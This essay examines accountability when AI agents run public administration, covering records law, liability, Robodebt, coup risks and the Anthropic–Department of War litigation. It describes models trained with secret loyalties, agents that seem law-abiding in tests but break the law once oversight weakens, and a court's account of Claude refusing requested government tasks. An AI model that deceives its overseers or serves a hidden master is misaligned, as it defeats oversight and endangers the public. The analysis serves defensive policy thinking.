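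The test can mislead when a decision has two sufficient grounds. A claimant who applied late and also earned too much would be refused even with an earlier application date. The testers should therefore change both facts together as well as separately. They also need the original model, which is another reason to preserve it.

If an agent only extracts the facts and a fixed rule makes the decision, the rule is the actual reason for it, and an appeal can focus on whether the agent read the documents correctly. This doesn't work for decisions that require judgement, where an official would have to form her own reasons.

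### When an AI log is a public record

Public records laws determine whether much of this evidence survives. Under the US National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026), using an AI platform doesn't create a federal record by itself. Whether something is a record depends on how an agency creates, keeps and uses it, for example whether staff relied on it to make a decision or shared it with others.

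| Probably a federal record | Probably not a federal record |
|---|---|
| Prompts that an agency saves and uses for official business | Search results that nobody uses |
| Outputs that it saves and uses for official business | Notes that an employee keeps for her own convenience |
| An audit trail that it captures and uses in an investigation | An audit trail that simply stays in the AI system |
| Models or code written by or for the agency | Standard commercial products such as ChatGPT |

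The guidance was written mainly for chatbots. The five common uses it lists are research, summarising documents, drafting, recording meetings and revising text, and none involves an agent that makes payments. A log of payments should normally qualify as a record, because the law requires agencies to document their decisions and "essential transactions". But a supplier or official could read the passage on audit trails as permission to delete an agent's log if nobody had yet used it in an investigation, and many victims won't complain until later.

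NARA also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, which is one used to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. If an agency treated an agent's working steps as intermediary records, it might keep the notice ending a benefit and delete the steps that led to it. The agency's duty to preserve evidence for legal proceedings might prevent this, but that duty usually applies only when someone expects a dispute.

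The treatment of commercial products leaves another gap, because the output an official relied on may be a record even though the model that produced it is not. NARA could close both gaps by requiring agencies to keep the complete log, instructions and model version whenever software changes someone's money, status or rights.

### Suppliers and state immunity

Victims usually have no contract with the company that supplied the agent, so they have to claim against the government. The government can then try to recover its losses from the supplier, but many technology contracts cap what a supplier must pay.

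Suppose an office pays €2 million a year for an agent, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. A fault stops €30 million in benefits that people were entitled to. The office still has to pay those benefits, and it spends another €5 million on interest, compensation and staff time. Even if the supplier were entirely responsible for the fault, taxpayers would bear at least €3 million of the extra cost. A higher limit would give the supplier more reason to test its product, but the supplier would probably also charge more.

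The supplier may also blame the office for giving the agent too much access. The contract should therefore specify who sets permissions, who approves updates and who pays when an update causes errors. It should also give courts and auditors access to evidence that the supplier might otherwise withhold as a trade secret.

The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let people seek compensation from producers for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property or data, but not for purely financial losses. Someone who became seriously ill after a defective agent stopped her benefit might have a claim against its producer, but someone who only lost a month's rent money would not.

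In the United States, people generally can't sue a state for money without its consent, which is why the Michigan ruling mattered. Federal law permits some claims over wrongs by federal employees but excludes decisions that involve policy discretion. An agency might argue that choosing to use an AI agent was such a decision. Australia's government doesn't have the same general immunity, but it was still uncertain whether it owed the Robodebt claimants a duty of care.

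Misfeasance claims are also difficult because they depend on what an official knew. Software has no knowledge or intention in the legal sense, so claimants would have to show that a person knowingly kept a harmful agent running or recklessly ignored the danger. An official who never looked at the error reports could try to use her ignorance as a defence. Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the Australian government liable for its officials' misfeasance. Proving what each official had known would have been the hard part.

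A compensation scheme that didn't require proof of fault would help with ordinary mistakes. If an agent wrongly stopped a payment, the office could restore the money with interest and pay a fixed sum for proven expenses, such as a landlord's late fee. It could do this within days and leave courts to decide the serious cases and any punishment. Giving A$200 to each of the 381,000 people who paid Robodebt debts would have cost about A$76 million on top of their refunds.

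### Are logs easier to question than officials?

Supporters of automation argue that software is easier to hold to account than people, who forget, lie and make decisions in unrecorded conversations. A good log can show exactly what an agent did, and experts can test the agent on thousands of cases. They can also rerun a case with a different surname on the form to see whether the result changes, which is impossible with a decision an official made years ago.

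Robodebt partly supports this argument. Because the software followed fixed rules, the government could identify the people whose income it had averaged and calculate their refunds. If officials had used their own methods in each case, the government might never have found many of the victims.

But investigators could not have learned from a log of the debts that the Cabinet proposal contained a false statement, or who had misled the ombudsman. They needed emails, legal advice and witnesses. In 2021, the judge already knew how the software worked and how much it had taken, yet saw little sign that officials knew it was unlawful. Documents about people's decisions made the later misfeasance claims possible.

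Courts can also trust a computer's records too much. Britain's state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on shortfalls recorded by Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little access to such evidence. In 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

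Logs are therefore better evidence of what an agent did than officials' memories are, provided that neither the agent nor its supplier can alter them and victims can examine them. They are poor evidence of why people gave the agent its powers or ignored its mistakes, so an agency should also keep the test results, legal advice and written approvals. It should give an independent auditor the power to inspect all these records without waiting for a complaint. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider creating an auditor for automated decisions. The government agreed to consider it, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

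Carney concludes that Australia has since restored adequate ways to correct individual mistakes, but has done too little to prevent system-wide harm. Amato's false debt came to light because she lost a tax refund and found a lawyer, but someone whom an agent underpays by A$20 a month may never notice. An auditor could help by checking cases in which nobody appealed.

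## Does replacing officials with software remove a check on rulers?

Auditors and courts can do little about a ruler who ignores them, but he still needs people to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If software did their work, he might need very few people.

A president might want to stop the benefits of 40,000 people who signed a petition against him. Today, managers would have to pass on the instruction, programmers would have to match the names to claims, and staff would have to answer calls from the people affected. If an AI agent ran the benefits system and obeyed whoever controlled its instructions, one loyal administrator could do it in a few hours.

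The argument has four steps:

1. A ruler can't run a state alone, so he depends on many people to carry out his orders.
2. When an order is plainly wrong, some of those people will refuse it, slow it down or report it.
3. Software that obeys whoever controls it does none of these things unless someone designs it to.
4. Each post that such software fills therefore leaves the ruler with fewer people to persuade.

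If an order must pass through 50 people, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it, the order has an 8 per cent chance of getting through. With five people, the chance rises to 77 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and people don't decide independently, because they can be encouraged by seeing someone refuse or frightened by seeing someone dismissed.

### Three routes to seizing power

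Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Davidson, who studies AI strategy at the research organisation Forethought, also discusses how coups work without AI in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three main routes to a coup.

The most direct way for a head of state to remove this check is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly designed to obey him. He then no longer needs the consent of the people they replaced.

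Secret loyalty is a different route, in which someone at an AI company, or an intruder, trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. Governments then install the model in their armies and ministries. This threatens elected leaders as much as it helps them, since the person giving the secret orders may not work for the government.

The last route is exclusive access, where a small group controls AI far more capable than anyone else's and uses it to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons. This route depends on a wide gap in capability, so it becomes harder if several companies have similar models and outsiders can use them.

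Only the first route depends on replacing officials. It is also the one an ordinary office can follow without meaning to, because each AI agent it installs to clear a backlog takes over work that an official might one day have refused to do.

### When people refused and when they obeyed

The premise that officials restrain rulers has a mixed record.

| Case | The order | What people did | Result |
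|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1920 | Wolfgang Kapp's plotters seized the capital and tried to govern | Civil servants wouldn't co-operate, the central bank withheld money and workers went on strike | The coup collapsed within days |
| Washington, 1973 | President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him | The two most senior justice officials refused and left; the third obeyed | The prosecutor went, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept another |
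| Beijing, 1989 | Chinese leaders ordered the army to clear protesters | General Xu Qinxian refused and went to prison; other commanders obeyed | Soldiers killed at least several hundred people |
| Moscow, 1991 | Plotters planned an assault on the Russian parliament | Elite units refused to attack | The coup collapsed in three days |
| Seoul, 2024 | President Yoon declared martial law and sent troops to parliament | Some soldiers and police held back | Lawmakers voted it down within hours |

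Refusing orders worked best against people whose authority was in doubt. Kapp and the Moscow plotters had only just claimed power, and anyone who obeyed them risked ending up on the losing side. China's leaders were firmly established and could replace a general who refused.

People may obey even when they would suffer little for refusing. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion of about 500 men that received orders to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, in July 1942. Their commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward at first, and the battalion killed some 1,500 people.

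Officials are even less likely to refuse when the harm is routine and administrative. Lawyers warned about Robodebt before it began, but officials still ran it for more than four years. Replacing those officials with an agent that followed the same unlawful rule would have removed a check that was hardly working.

The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Rulers need people to carry out their orders, but those people stop them only sometimes, usually when the order is shocking and the ruler looks likely to fail. A refusal can help even if it doesn't stop the order, because finding someone willing takes time and attracts attention. Nixon had to go to three officials before one would fire the Watergate special prosecutor, and the refusals became national news.

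### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the person they work for orders it. The law would give agents duties, so an agent could violate a statute, but it wouldn't make them legal persons with full rights. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before entrusting them with public power.

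An agent of this kind would check the president's order against the benefits statute, find that signing a petition is not a ground for stopping a payment, and refuse. Soldiers already have a similar duty under military law to disobey manifestly illegal orders.

Few orders are so clear. The president might first issue an emergency decree that lets ministers suspend payments to anyone "endangering public order". Lawyers could argue for months about whether the decree is valid and whether it covers a petition. The agent could refer the order to a court and keep paying until the court rules, which would cost the state some money but protect people who may be innocent. But if the doubtful order was to evacuate a town before a flood, waiting for a court could kill people. Legislators would have to decide in advance, for each kind of action, what an agent does while it waits.

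Mistaken refusals would also greatly outnumber correct ones if illegal orders are rare. If a government's agents received a million orders a year, 100 of them illegal, and refused 95 per cent of the illegal orders and 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones, they would make 95 correct refusals and about 1,000 mistaken ones. Officials would soon learn to treat a refusal as a malfunction. But that is only four or five refusals each working day, so a small panel of judges could review them all, provided the government couldn't override a refusal before the panel ruled.

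The panel matters because somebody has to interpret the law. If the government's own lawyers do it, the ruler is close to judging his own orders, and if the supplier does it, a company decides what the state may do. A developer could train an agent to predict how an independent court would rule, but its predictions would be least reliable for kinds of abuse that no court had considered.

A ruler can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI agent that followed every valid statute would then have obeyed that cabinet's laws. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay, defines a law-following agent as one that obeys "some defined set" of rules. That set could include constitutional rights that an ordinary statute can't remove, though whoever defines the set would then have great power.

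The easiest way for someone who controls the model to get around the safeguard is to retrain it to obey or replace it with one that never refuses. The safeguard might also fail without tampering. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent may appear law-abiding during tests and break the law once oversight weakens. More than 30 contributors to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

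### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute about who may limit a government's use of AI reached the US courts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, while discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department of War demanded terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

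According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March, the government formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

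| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk, under the law used | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September, for the Department by 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the Department acted over a contract term |
| Later position | Still in force after the Washington ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

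The difference in wording partly explains the split, because it is harder to call an American supplier an adversary. But the judges also read the facts differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Department used Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model already installed on the Department's systems. She also noted that a senior Department official had told the company "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation, which did not suggest that he feared sabotage.

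The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) put more weight on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once blocked tasks government users requested. It also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. In the majority's view, the Department could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. In the San Francisco case, no one disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the designation that he had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

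Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban on federal use and the boycott by contractors. As of 20 November, the full Washington court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would.

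### Should a supplier or a government set the limits?

The government's case is mainly about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. A commander also needs to know before a battle that his equipment will work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company selling it essential software while reserving control over lawful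 military uses.

Anthropic denied wanting to second-guess operations and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with personal data. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported the second point in a court brief, arguing that existing law doesn't adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance. If they are right, "all lawful uses" permits a great deal that legislators never considered. In asking for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

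Under both courts' reasoning, the Department can still buy from someone else, which makes suppliers a much weaker check than officials. A ruler needs many officials to cooperate but only one supplier. If five companies could each supply a suitable model and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only 17 per cent of the time. In the February meeting, Hegseth said that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

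A supplier strong enough to stop a government from waging an unlawful war would also be dangerous, because it could block a lawful defence. A statute that set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind every supplier and the Department, and voters could change it through their representatives. Until legislators pass one, a supplier's terms may fill the gap, but only weakly, especially if the supplier can't see how its customer uses the model.

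### What software could do better than officials

Officials also use their discretion to defeat lawful democratic decisions. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many southern officials resisted. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent in the army. Across the South, registrars used literacy tests to turn away Black voters while passing white ones. Software that registered everyone who met the same published conditions would have stopped those registrars from applying the tests unequally.

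Supporters of automation can also argue that software can't be bribed, and that a good action log would at least record that someone had ordered 40,000 benefits stopped.

Those advantages depend on who controls the software. If one person in 100 takes bribes, a city with 200 building inspectors can expect two corrupt ones, who together handle 1 per cent of the cases. If the city instead uses an AI agent controlled by one administrator for all inspections, there is a 1 per cent chance that every case is open to bribery. The average amount of corruption is the same, but with 200 inspectors, residents can usually find an honest one to complain to.

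Applying the law evenly has the same weakness. The literacy test was unfair partly because registrars applied it unevenly, but a legislature could have written an equally racist rule and had software apply it perfectly. A few lax or decent registrars let some voters through, and a program would have rejected those voters too.

Armies complicate the argument further, because officers who can refuse to support a coup can also stage one. Soldiers overthrew many elected governments in the 20th century. Automated weapons could make such coups harder if they rejected unlawful orders from anyone, including generals, but would make them much easier if they obeyed whoever had the password.

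### Safeguards against one person controlling the agents

Several arrangements could restore some of the friction that officials provide. The table applies each to the president's order to stop 40,000 benefits.

| Safeguard | How it would help | What it would fail to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Divided control | The president's office can't change the agent's instructions without a second institution's digital signature | A party that controls both institutions, or an emergency law that removes the second signature |
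| Independent audit | Inspectors find the order in the log and publish it | A fast seizure of power, a well-hidden loyalty in the model, or a ruler who dismisses the inspectors |
| Minimum of human posts | A set number of people must approve or carry out each stage | Loyalists in those posts, or tired people who approve everything |
| Agents that refuse illegal orders | The agent refers the order to judges | A change in the law, or a retrained model |
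| Cap on harmful actions | The payment system allows only 500 stoppages a day | Slow persecution, or a ruler who can raise the cap |

Divided control does the most to block a sudden order because it works before anyone is harmed. Formal approval from two institutions is not enough. If both use the same supplier, a secret loyalty in its model could affect them both, so the second institution should run its checks on different software and hold its own keys. A legislature or court would be a better choice than another ministry, whose head the president can dismiss. Divided control would slow urgent repairs, but an office could reduce the delay by letting either institution stop an agent alone while requiring both to restart or change it.

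Auditing depends heavily on how well auditors are protected from the government they audit. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct in US federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. An auditor would be harder to silence if the legislature appointed her and a court automatically received a copy of each log.

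Human posts are useful only if the people in them differ from one another. In the earlier example, 50 people, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing, let an order through 8 per cent of the time. A ruler who filled the posts with loyalists, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of refusing, would succeed 78 per cent of the time. Permanent civil servants chosen by an independent commission would be harder to replace with loyalists. They would also need ordinary cases to work on, because people who spend ten years only waiting for an illegal order may no longer understand the system well enough to recognise one.

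The cap is the crudest of the five safeguards and the easiest to build. At 500 stoppages a day, the president would need 80 days to cut off all 40,000 people. Most of them would still be receiving their money for nearly six weeks, which would give the first victims time to find a lawyer. A genuine reform that ended a benefit for 40,000 people would face the same delay, but it would come with a statute, and the second institution could confirm that before signing a higher cap.

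Governments would have to build these protections before agents take over the work, because a ruler who already commands the agents has little reason to accept limits on them. An auditor could then test the protections by sending a fake order to stop the benefits of a list of invented critics, through the same channel that a president's office would use. The auditor would check whether the agent refused the order, whether the payment system held it, and whether any person reported it.
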